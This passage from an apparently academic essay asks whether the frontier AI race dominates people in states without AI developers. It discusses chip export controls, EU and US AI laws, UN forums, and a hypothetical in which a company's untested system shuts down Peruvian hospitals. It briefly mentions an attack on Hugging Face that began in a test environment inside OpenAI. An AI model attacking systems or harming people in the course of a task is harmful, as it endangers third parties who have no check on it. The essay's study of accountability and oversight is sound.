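Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers within their own borders, pool resources with their neighbours and keep open-weight models, which anyone can download, in reserve. They compare this with Europe's decision to build its own satellite navigation system because the United States could deny it GPS. These are sensible precautions against a power to withhold AI, but they do almost nothing about the power to endanger people with it.

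A seat where the racers make decisions would be more useful, but few outsiders have one. Only the United States and China take part in their dialogue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty to stop the race, would also begin with an executive council of those two countries. The council is expected to add other states that have "significant power or specific leverage over AI development", but stay small enough to act quickly. So even under a plan meant to protect everyone, a state would probably get a seat only if it already had such power or leverage.

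A lever is a way to stop a racer or make it worse off if it ignores an objection. It comes closest to what republicans mean by a check, because it can work even on a racer that does not care about outsiders. A seat without a lever guarantees only that the racers will hear an objection before they carry on.

### Permission to compute

The most tangible means of influence is control of the computers that train and run AI. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China had 15 per cent. Woodward and Rogoyski also put the two countries' combined share at about 90 per cent, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else.

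Even that tenth gives other states less control than it might seem to. On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China. Chinese companies had been renting access abroad to chips they could not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, says the requirement is meant to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS 2026).

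The same rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, describes an exclusion for buyers with American headquarters. A Malaysian company that wants these chips for a data centre in Malaysia now needs an American licence, while a qualifying American company can buy them for a data centre there without one, though its supplier must report the sale. The public has sixty days to comment, but the comment period opened only when the rule was already in force.

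This is some of the best evidence for the kind of difference in standing Gädeke has in mind, since the two companies might run identical data centres, and which of them needs permission depends on their nationality. The American government makes this distinction because it fears the chips will end up in China, but it did not need the five countries' agreement to act on that fear.

Other states have fared better. Under a July rule described in BIS (2026), the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there can get advanced chips without a licence. This is a real benefit, but Washington granted it and can presumably take it away, so on chips, at least, the Emirates resemble the slave who has learned to stay on his master's good side.

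China is building similar controls. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft that would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reports that the draft covers installing restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or an app, and that it exempts technology that is already openly released. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban outright the export of core technology behind large models trained on sensitive national data. Chinese officials had also discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Nobody can take back models that people have already downloaded, but states that use Chinese models to protect themselves against US restrictions depend on the Chinese government for access to future ones.

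### Four borderline cases

**A citizen of a racing state.** A nurse in Ohio may worry about AI as much as the nurse in Lima does. Her vote will almost certainly never decide what the American government does about it. If influence means the chance of changing the outcome by oneself, she is an outsider too. But no single voter controls any government, and republican theorists ask instead whether citizens can control it together and whether each has a fair share in that control.

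If a company wants to build a data centre in her town, the nurse in Ohio can also complain to local officials who need her vote. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey in which Americans' opposition to data centres in their own area rose 12 points in four months. A nurse in Chengdu also lives in a racing state, but she cannot vote its leaders out, so in this respect she is more like the nurse in Lima than the one in Ohio. Citizenship of a racing state therefore matters mostly for the control it gives people, which is sometimes very little.

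The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. If either stopped supplying the racers, it would slow the race more than any protest could. But existing data centres would keep running. Withholding machines would take longer to have an effect than withholding chips, because chip factories could keep using the machines they have.

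American law also affects both supply chains. A 2024 BIS rule extended American controls on chipmaking equipment to some goods made in other countries. The January 2026 rule on sales to China barred exporters from filling Chinese orders with chip factory capacity diverted from American customers. This condition covered factories around the world, including the kind Taiwan is known for.

Taiwan also has the problem that it relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, so a threat to cut off American AI companies would be hard to believe. Pettit thinks a power dominates less if using it is difficult or harms whoever holds it. By the same reasoning, leverage protects people less if using it would ruin them. The Netherlands would suffer less than Taiwan from using its leverage, though the harm would not be small. Unlike most states, both countries would have a good claim to a seat on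 the proposed treaty's council.

AI companies do not want to lose the EU market, and the EU has a law that applies to the models themselves. Schwab and colleagues looked at twenty jurisdictions without a leading developer, including the EU, and found that only 22 per cent of their relevant provisions were binding. Outside the EU, none places a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Several have set up bodies to test AI, but almost none of these bodies has the power to act on its findings.

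It is unclear how far the EU's power extends beyond Europe. Schwab and colleagues describe Christoph's argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give the full safety paperwork only to Europeans. Iradukunda argues that companies that sign the EU's code of practice will follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a different version for each market would be expensive. If Iradukunda is right, the nurse in Lima gets some protection from European regulators, though she has no more control over them than over American ones. Leicht is sceptical of the whole approach because the EU has repeatedly delayed implementing its law and may not dare to enforce it against American companies.

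Control over access to their market gives Europeans influence over what companies sell there, but a dangerous system can do harm before anyone sells it. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, began in a test environment inside OpenAI. Woodward and Rogoyski think regulators focus too much on the terms on which companies release models and too little on failures like this one. A company that expected to win the race might even give up European customers for a while, which would leave Europeans exposed to the danger without that influence.

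A poor state with none of these can still pass laws. Schwab and colleagues find that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample. But they write that every jurisdiction they studied "must govern models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". A small market also gives a company little reason to comply. Segal warns that technology companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over tax or regulation. If Pettit's eyeball test can apply to states, a government that drops a safety rule for fear of this would fail it.

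Poor states often take no part in negotiations as well. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 AI treaty, but none was African. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the responsible committee in 2025, after the text was final.

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) is more hopeful about what it calls technological swing states, which are not committed to either side. It argues that they can benefit from the secrecy around AI systems by offering transparent institutions where nobody can offer transparent technology. This might give a well-placed state some influence over international procedures. But the paper acknowledges that it pays little attention to multinational companies, and a company can ignore a procedure more easily than a shortage of chips. A poor state that neither side is trying to win over would lack even this bargaining power.

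### More or less of an outsider

These cases do not divide neatly into racers and outsiders, or even fall on a single scale, because a state can influence one part of the race but not another. The EU has more say over the models that companies sell than over those they test privately. Taiwan can affect next year's supply of chips but not the chips already in use.

This poses little difficulty for agent-centred republicans, who already think that domination comes in degrees. They can say that a leading developer dominates people in a poor state more than it dominates the Dutch, whose government has something to threaten it with. They can also say that it dominates the executives of rival companies less than the nurse in Lima, because those executives can bargain by offering to show restraint themselves.

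Accusing a developer of dominating outsiders may carry little force if its own executives are also dominated to some extent. Critics can make the accusation stronger by naming a particular power, such as the power to test a dangerous system without permission, and the people who have no check on it.

Differences of degree are harder for Gädeke to accommodate, because she ties domination to a difference in status. She discusses Pettit's idea of a "vulnerability class", a group of people exposed to interference because of a marker they share. Having little leverage is not such a marker, because people can't see it by looking at someone. Nationality is one, as the companies in Malaysia have found, but dividing people by nationality oddly puts the powerless nurse in Chengdu among the racers and a European regulator among the outsiders.

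Her theory therefore supports the claim that the race dominates some outsiders, but not that it dominates all of them. It applies best to people whose nationality or political position allows the racers to disregard them, and whose governments cannot make the racers listen. That includes most people in poor states and perhaps many in China, but the Dutch are a doubtful case. The agent-centred view covers more people, but it implies that some of them are dominated only slightly. On either view, borderline cases do not weaken the argument for clearer ones, and the nurse in Lima is a much clearer case than the nurse in Ohio.

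## Who owes outsiders accountability on each view

Suppose a company, A, has built an AI system that writes software and can also break into computers. A's home state, X, has licensed the system's release and lets A decide when to stop testing. A's engineers ask for three more months of testing, but a rival company, B, is about to launch a similar system, so A releases its own immediately. Within weeks the system has shut down hospital computers across Peru, and patients have died. Peru has no AI developer, and nobody there had a say in what A or X decided.

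Peru's government could ask for money, for help, or for an explanation from somebody it can punish. A company could provide money or help without being accountable to anyone in Peru, though people tend to treat all three requests as the same.

### Paying, helping and answering

Whoever is *liable* for a harm has to pay for it. A's insurer could pay Peru without anyone at A explaining what went wrong. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, October 2026) reported on Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A lawsuit can also force a company to explain itself, for instance if the court orders it to hand over its test results. But if A settles early on condition of confidentiality, Peru gets the money without learning what went wrong.

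*Forward-looking responsibility*, as in Young's social connection model, is a duty to help put things right. This duty can exist even if no particular person is entitled to demand that anyone carry it out.

Accountability requires somebody who can judge conduct and impose a consequence for it. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, add that both sides must generally recognise the standards and the judge's authority. If Peru's intelligence service wrecked A's computers in revenge, A would suffer a consequence without being held to account.

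Grant and Keohane also distinguish accountability from checks and balances. An American president's veto stops a bill before it becomes law, whereas Congress can impeach a president only for something already done. Accountability always comes afterwards, although the prospect of it may deter people beforehand. This is a serious limitation with AI, because a large enough disaster would leave nobody to hold anyone accountable. Defenders of the republican view therefore have reason to want a check on A before it releases a system, as well as accountability afterwards.

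### Those who gave the power and those who live with it

Two common answers to who may hold the powerful to account are the people who entrusted them with power (what Grant and Keohane call the delegation model) and the people their decisions affect (the participation model). In a democracy these are mostly the same people, since voters choose the government and live under its laws, so elections satisfy both models.

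Across borders, those who give an institution its power differ from those its decisions affect. Governments created the World Bank and pay for it, and when its chief economist, Joseph Stiglitz, antagonised the American government, he had to resign. Grant and Keohane say that this is how delegation is supposed to work. But the Bank also says it wants to empower poor people, who live with the results of its loans and may want something quite different from what the US Treasury wants.

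By the standards of delegation, A may have done nothing wrong. Its managers answer to its shareholders, who are probably pleased that it beat B. Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object when a firm gains at outsiders' expense. A also answers to X, and it kept to its licence terms. X answers to its own voters, whose hospitals are still working. Peruvians never gave power to A or X, so any claim they have must come from being affected by the decision.

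The participation model includes too many people, because almost everyone is affected by almost everything. Grant and Keohane point out that it would entitle anyone who buys petrol to take part in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil producers' cartel. Within a country, the law settles who belongs to the public, but the world as a whole has no such public. In surveys from the 1990s, only 15 per cent of people identified mainly with their continent or the world.

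Theories of domination can help the participation model avoid giving everyone a say in everything, though Grant and Keohane do not use them for this purpose. A patient whose hospital stops working may lose every choice she has, while a driver who pays more for petrol has less money to spend. Pettit's focus on the basic liberties would give the patient a much stronger claim to a hearing than the driver.

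Outsiders may have a claim to accountability without being able to press it. Grant and Keohane list seven ways to hold powerful bodies accountable in world politics, through superiors, supervising states, funders, courts, markets, peers and public opinion. Outside its home country, a company answers mainly to markets and public opinion. These can be effective, as when activists in the late 1990s damaged Nike's reputation over its contractors' sweatshops, although the company had not necessarily broken any law. But A's customers got a new product three months early, and its investors would have been more likely to punish it for waiting than for releasing early.

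X is even harder to hold accountable. Powerful democracies answer to their own citizens, which can make them less considerate of everybody else. France, Germany and Russia denied that the American attack on Iraq in 2003 was legitimate, but the United States attacked anyway. Poor states that need loans, by contrast, often have to answer to the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Grant and Keohane write, "Those who would hold power-wielders to account need power themselves."

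### What Peru may demand

None of the philosophers discussed so far wrote about a case like this one, so the demands below are inferences from their views.

An agent-centred republican would direct Peru's complaint at A and X. A chose the release date knowing its tests were unfinished. X could have refused the licence or insisted on the extra three months. Peru would have had a complaint even if the system had turned out harmless, because A and X could have put Peruvians in danger whenever they liked. Compensation for the deaths would leave A and X with the same power.

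On this view, A and X owe outsiders checks that outsiders themselves can trigger. Peru might be entitled to ask an independent panel to inspect a system before its release, and A would have to wait for the result. After a disaster, Peru might bring A before a tribunal that could suspend its licence. X's own regulator would not be enough, because Peruvians would then be safe only as long as X cared about them.

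Peru's government should be able to start an inspection but not decide its outcome. If it could veto any release it disliked, it would have uncontrolled power over A and over patients elsewhere whom the system might help. The panel would need checks of its own, such as fixed terms and a right of appeal. Lovett and Pettit give little guidance on how to design such a body, because they set aside the possibility that international institutions might control states.

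It also matters who may complain on Peruvians' behalf. Pettit accepts that domination matters only because of what it does to individual people, so the claim belongs to the nurse in Lima and people like her. Gädeke explains that, for Pettit, states have a valid claim to non-domination only if they are "fit to speak for their people", so a dictator could not use the deaths to demand more power for himself. Yet his subjects would be just as exposed to A as Peruvians are, and they would have no way to complain if the panel listened only to governments. The panel should probably hear from hospitals and trade unions too.

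On the agent-centred view, B need not answer for these deaths, because it has released nothing. It does owe outsiders the same kind of check on its own systems.

If many participants sustain domination together, more of them are accountable, though not all for the same thing. In *Who Should Fight Domination?*, Gädeke (2021) argues that dominators, peripheral agents and the dominated themselves share a *political* responsibility, because each occupies a position that helps to reproduce domination. They must acknowledge and undermine that position instead of simply using it. She distinguishes this from *moral* responsibility for how someone acts in such a situation. Bystanders who play no part in the domination have only a limited duty to support the struggle against it.

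Gädeke worries that people can reproduce domination while trying to do justice. Suppose A, which is rich and technically able, repairs every hospital in Peru but chooses the contractors, the software and the order of repairs itself. A would still be making the decisions, and Peruvians would still be hoping that it made good ones. A's repairs would look admirable if responsibility fell simply on whoever was most capable, but on Gädeke's account, A would do better to hand over its test results and accept conditions that Peru had helped to write.

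Other participants could also undermine their positions. X could give up its claim to decide alone how much danger foreigners should face. Investors and chip suppliers could make their money or chips conditional on outside checks. B would have to explain what it had done to keep up the pressure, including whether it had lobbied against a compulsory waiting period. Gourevitch might go further and count B as one of Peru's masters if B defends the race, which would make B's duties much more like A's.

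Gädeke gives the nurse a responsibility as well, but does not mean that the nurse is to blame. The nurse might meet this responsibility by refusing to treat compensation as a favour and pressing her government to demand a hearing. *Structural injustice, epistemic opacity, and the responsibilities of the oppressed* (Jugov and Ypi, 2019) holds that such responsibilities come in degrees, depending on how aware people are of the injustice. A nurse who had never heard of A could hardly be expected to do much about it.

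If competition itself dominates Peruvians, punishing A would do them little good, since B or some other company would soon be in the same position. Peru would first demand new rules under which no company gains by releasing a system early. It would address this demand to the governments that make the rules, because Peruvians live with the results of a competition they have no part in regulating. B's home state and X could impose the same waiting period on both companies, or confiscate any profit a company made by cutting its tests short.

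It is harder to say who would owe Peru an explanation. Hasan, who thinks laws and institutions dominate, could point to X's licensing law and ask X to justify it. Roberts, who holds nobody in particular responsible, has no obvious person to point to. Grant and Keohane insist that even "market accountability" means answering to investors and consumers, not to "an abstract force called 'the market'", and such a force cannot give Peru an explanation either.

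Young would ask A, B, X, their investors, their customers and Peruvians themselves to join in changing the process that left Peru exposed. But she largely lets them choose how to help, so A could point to the safety research it funds and B to a public statement it signed, and Peru would struggle to prove that either had done too little. Peru could still blame A for a specific wrong, such as hiding a test result. If A followed normal practice, however, Peru would have many potential allies under Young's model but no one who clearly had to answer to it.

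| View | From whom | What Peru may demand | On what ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only agents dominate | A and X; B only for its own systems | Checks that outsiders can trigger, before and after a release | A and X could endanger Peruvians at their own discretion |
| Many participants sustain domination | A, X, B, investors and suppliers, each according to its role | That each undermine its own position, for example by sharing control or attaching conditions to money and chips | Their positions help to keep Peruvians powerless |
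| Competition dominates | The governments that set the rules for A and B | Common rules that remove the gain from an early release | Peruvians live under a competition they have no part in regulating |
| The race is unjust without dominating | Everyone who contributes to it, including some Peruvians | That they join in collective reform | Their actions contribute to an unjust process |

Peru could make all of these demands at once, but meeting one would not always meet the others. Suppose A and X accepted inspections at Peru's request while the race continued unchanged. An agent-centred republican would be largely satisfied, but someone who thinks competition dominates would not. The reverse would be true if X and B's home state agreed on a common waiting period but let nobody outside those two countries complain about it.

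### If everyone is responsible, does anybody answer?

One objection to spreading responsibility widely is that an outsider such as Peru may have nobody to question, because everyone can admit to a small share and leave the rest to others.

Stephanie Collins's *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013) starts from two plausible claims: only moral agents can have duties to act, and nobody has a duty to do something they are unable to do. If only the racers together can make the race safe, no single racer has a duty to do it, because none can. The racers as a group have no duty either, because they are not organised enough to be an agent. So it seems that nobody has a duty to make the race safe.

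Collins answers that each of them can have a *collectivisation duty*, a duty to take steps towards forming an organised group. Once the group exists, it has the duty to act.

Collins, in *Group duties*, calls agents who share neither goals nor a way of making decisions a "combination", and argues that a combination cannot have moral duties. Gendreau (2020), in a review also titled *Group Duties*, explains that a group counts as a "collective" only if it has both shared goals and a shared decision procedure. Collins interprets the claim that a group without such a procedure ought to do something as giving each member a duty to coordinate. Björnsson, in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, calls this one of the book's two most original claims. On this reading, "the racers must protect Peru" is a claim about what A, B and X must each do to get the others to act with them.

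The idea also makes sense of the two sunbathers who failed to save a drowning child because each wrongly assumed that the other would not help. Collins argues in *Beyond Individualism* that people have a duty to signal that they are willing to coordinate. Either sunbather could have done so by shouting across the beach. AI executives' public calls in 2026 to slow down were signals of this kind, if they were sincere.

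In the Peruvian case, A, B and X would have to help create a body that could inspect AI systems, stop a release and hear complaints from abroad. It is reasonable to expect more of powerful participants because their efforts are more likely to work. A customer who pays for A's chatbot cannot set up such a body. Until the body exists, Peru can still ask each powerful participant what it has done to create one, and can check the answers by looking at whether B has let inspectors in and whether X has offered to negotiate.

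Collins argues that wealthy, powerful states have duties, and that their citizens must do their part in getting the state to fulfil them. If X is the United States, the nurse in Ohio may have a duty to press her government to give the nurse in Lima a hearing, even though she had no power to delay A's release.

The reply has two weaknesses. First, if the racers set up the body alone, it may be a cartel with no outside check. To prevent this, outsiders would need the power to trigger its inquiries and appoint some of its members. Second, nobody can yet punish A, B or X for failing to set up the body, so they would have a duty without being accountable for it.

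Outsiders may be able to address this by organising too. Grant and Keohane describe how poor countries used talks at the World Trade Organization to attack rich countries' farm subsidies, which were seven times as large as all official development aid. Rich governments found the subsidies hard to defend, partly because they had spent years criticising one another's. The poor countries also refused to sign trade agreements without concessions, and the organisation began, haltingly, to restrict the subsidies. Peru alone has little to withhold from A or X, but a group of states that bought their AI systems together would have more.

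### If only named agents answer, can each point to its rivals?

The agent-centred view has the opposite problem, because each party has a defence and the three defences could all be true. A will say that B left it no choice, B will say that it released nothing, and X will say that another state would have licensed the system if X had refused.

They don't all answer Peru's question, though. Peru can ask why A released its system untested even if B would have released a similar one a month later. Peru's hospitals might have used that month to repair their software, or B might have finished its tests. Peru is asking about A's own decision, and "B would have done the same" is at best a reason to question B too.

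A's excuse also depends on what it did to find out whether B would wait. *Distributing Collective Obligation* argues that a group member who cannot play their part without the others needs more than a reasonable belief that the others will not play theirs. By that standard, A could not excuse itself just by predicting that B would press on. It would have to show, at least, that it had been ready to wait and had told B so. If A had done so, B would have to explain its refusal.

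A might reply that it and B were never a group with a shared obligation. The paper holds that an unorganised collection of people can have such an obligation, which Collins denies. But Collins could reach much the same conclusion, because A's own duty to coordinate would require it to approach B.

A procedure can also make blaming a rival less useful. When several people wrongfully cause one injury, many legal systems let the victim recover the full amount from any of them, and leave whoever pays to pursue the others for their shares. An inquiry into the hospital deaths could follow the same principle. Peru would bring one complaint, the inquiry would summon A, B and X together, and each would have to prove its own excuses. Peru could then start without knowing which company had pushed the other.

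Some excuses may hold. If A really had no acceptable alternative, it did not dominate Peruvians on the agent-centred view, and the next question is whether X did, since X could have made A wait. If X had no choice either, perhaps because a hostile state was about to overtake it, nobody may have dominated Peru through this release, and Peru could complain only of injustice. But X would have had to show somebody with the power to reject the excuse that it had no choice, and no racing state has to do that at present.

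### State laws in America

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI systems. According to *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the state frameworks all require companies to publish information, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, and they cap total penalties for incidents at between $1 million and $3 million. These are small sums for companies that investors value at more than a trillion dollars. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law.

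Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, so a foreigner cannot bring a case. However, the office must accept incident reports from the public, and the law defines catastrophic risk partly by the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, without requiring that they live in California. A hospital in Lima could send in a report, but California would not have to give it a hearing.

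New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the payments-industry news site The Paypers, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The developers will answer to New York's officials. A Peruvian will be able to read what the developers publish and write to the attorney general, who will decide whether to act.

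Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An independent audit is closer to a republican check than a company's report on itself. But the audits follow a yearly schedule, so people abroad who have a complaint cannot trigger one.

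### Three proposals in Congress

The federal proposals of late 2026 are much stronger, though none is yet law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Developers would be accountable to the American government, which is accountable to Americans.

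FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act*, provides for oversight of AI "in interstate and foreign commerce". That phrase describes what Congress would regulate and does not by itself give anyone abroad a right to complain.

MONITOR would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, so it comes closest to X's licence. If X's officials had run the tests themselves or insisted on seeing the results, A might have had to wait, and Peruvians would have been safer. But an official who worried only about attacks on hospitals at home might have approved the system.

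The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and have models tested before internal use and before release. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, partly because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take eighteen months.

SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A Peruvian hospital seems to qualify, but American courts do not always keep foreigners' cases. In 1986 a federal judge in New York sent the claims over the Bhopal gas disaster to India's courts, although the Indian plant's parent company was American. The final wording of the SAFE AI Act could matter greatly to foreign victims. Even at best, a right to sue would help them only after a disaster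 and would not let them request an inspection beforehand.

In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs wants a law under which "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise". This closely fits the republican view that freedom means not being subject to a master, even a kindly one, but it covers only Americans. Don Beyer, another sponsor, speaks of a safer future "for the country and the world", though the American government would decide how much of that safety the rest of the world received.

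Congress could improve the position of the nurse in Lima without giving foreigners a veto. It could require the new regulator to consider harm abroad, take requests for evaluation from foreign governments and publish its reasons when it refuses one. Grant and Keohane suggest something similar to the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency announces a proposed rule and invites responses before deciding. A right to comment is weak, but it would require officials to receive an objection from Peru before a system was released.

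### Forums at the United Nations

Peru can take part in discussions of AI governance at the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a forty-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all member states, whether or not they have an AI industry. The Assembly planned the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

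AI developers do not answer to either body. The panel assesses research but does not tell governments what to do, and the dialogue cannot summon or punish companies. Peru therefore has a seat but no way to hold developers accountable, and individual Peruvians have no seat of their own.

The panel could still be useful. Grant and Keohane think information may be the easiest part of accountability to achieve internationally, while sanctions are the weak point. If the panel explained how untested systems endanger hospitals, governments could use its findings when deciding which systems to buy, and A would have more reason to worry about its reputation. But the General Assembly limited both bodies to non-military AI. If X's army had ordered the system that shut down the hospitals, Peru could not properly have raised the matter in either body.
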